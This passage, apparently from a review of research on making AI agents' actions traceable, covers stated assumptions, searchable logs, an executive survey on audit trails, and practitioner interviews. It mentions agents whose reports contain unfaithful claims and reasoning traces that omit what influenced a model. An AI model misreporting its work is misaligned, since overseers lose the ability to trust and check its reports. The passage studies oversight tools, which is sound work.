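**Stating assumptions.** If the agent had reported "I used one fly to represent the group", a biologist would have seen the problem at once. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, which was small, a display that listed assumptions didn't help people catch more errors. But the display also included several other features, so listing assumptions still needs to be tested separately.

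**Keeping a record that people can search later.** A complete record is of little use if nobody can find the relevant part. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. A reader who doubts the answer needs a way to go straight from the name of a city to the step that produced it. Of the four choices, this one has the most direct support. Yang and colleagues found that a second model could detect most of the unfaithful claims in agents' reports by checking them against the log, though a person might not do as well.

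Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest adding the agent's intentions, its reasoning and proposed tests to the tools developers already use to compare versions of code. They didn't build or test this.

Companies already want such records. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives who help decide how their organisations govern AI. Of these, 76.1% rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical for trusting agents' decisions, and 80.2% said the same of safeguards that automatically block an agent if it breaks a policy. Forty percent rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical, but that figure leaves out those who rated it critical, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

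Ten interviews with practitioners help to explain what they want from records about agents. Some of their organisations have thousands of agents, which employees without technical training can create. An agent often has the same access as the person who made it. If someone who may see patients' medical records shares her agent with a colleague who may not, the colleague could see them through the agent. To find out how this happened, an investigator needs to know who owned the agent, what permissions it had and which other agents it contacted. The agent's reasons for a particular answer might not help.

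The practitioners also wanted traces of the agent's reasoning, which they believed would show how it reached a decision, but reasoning text can leave out what influenced a model. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance tools, so they have a commercial interest in this demand. Their survey measures what executives think they need and doesn't test whether an audit trail would help anyone find a mistake, or whether anyone would have time to read it.
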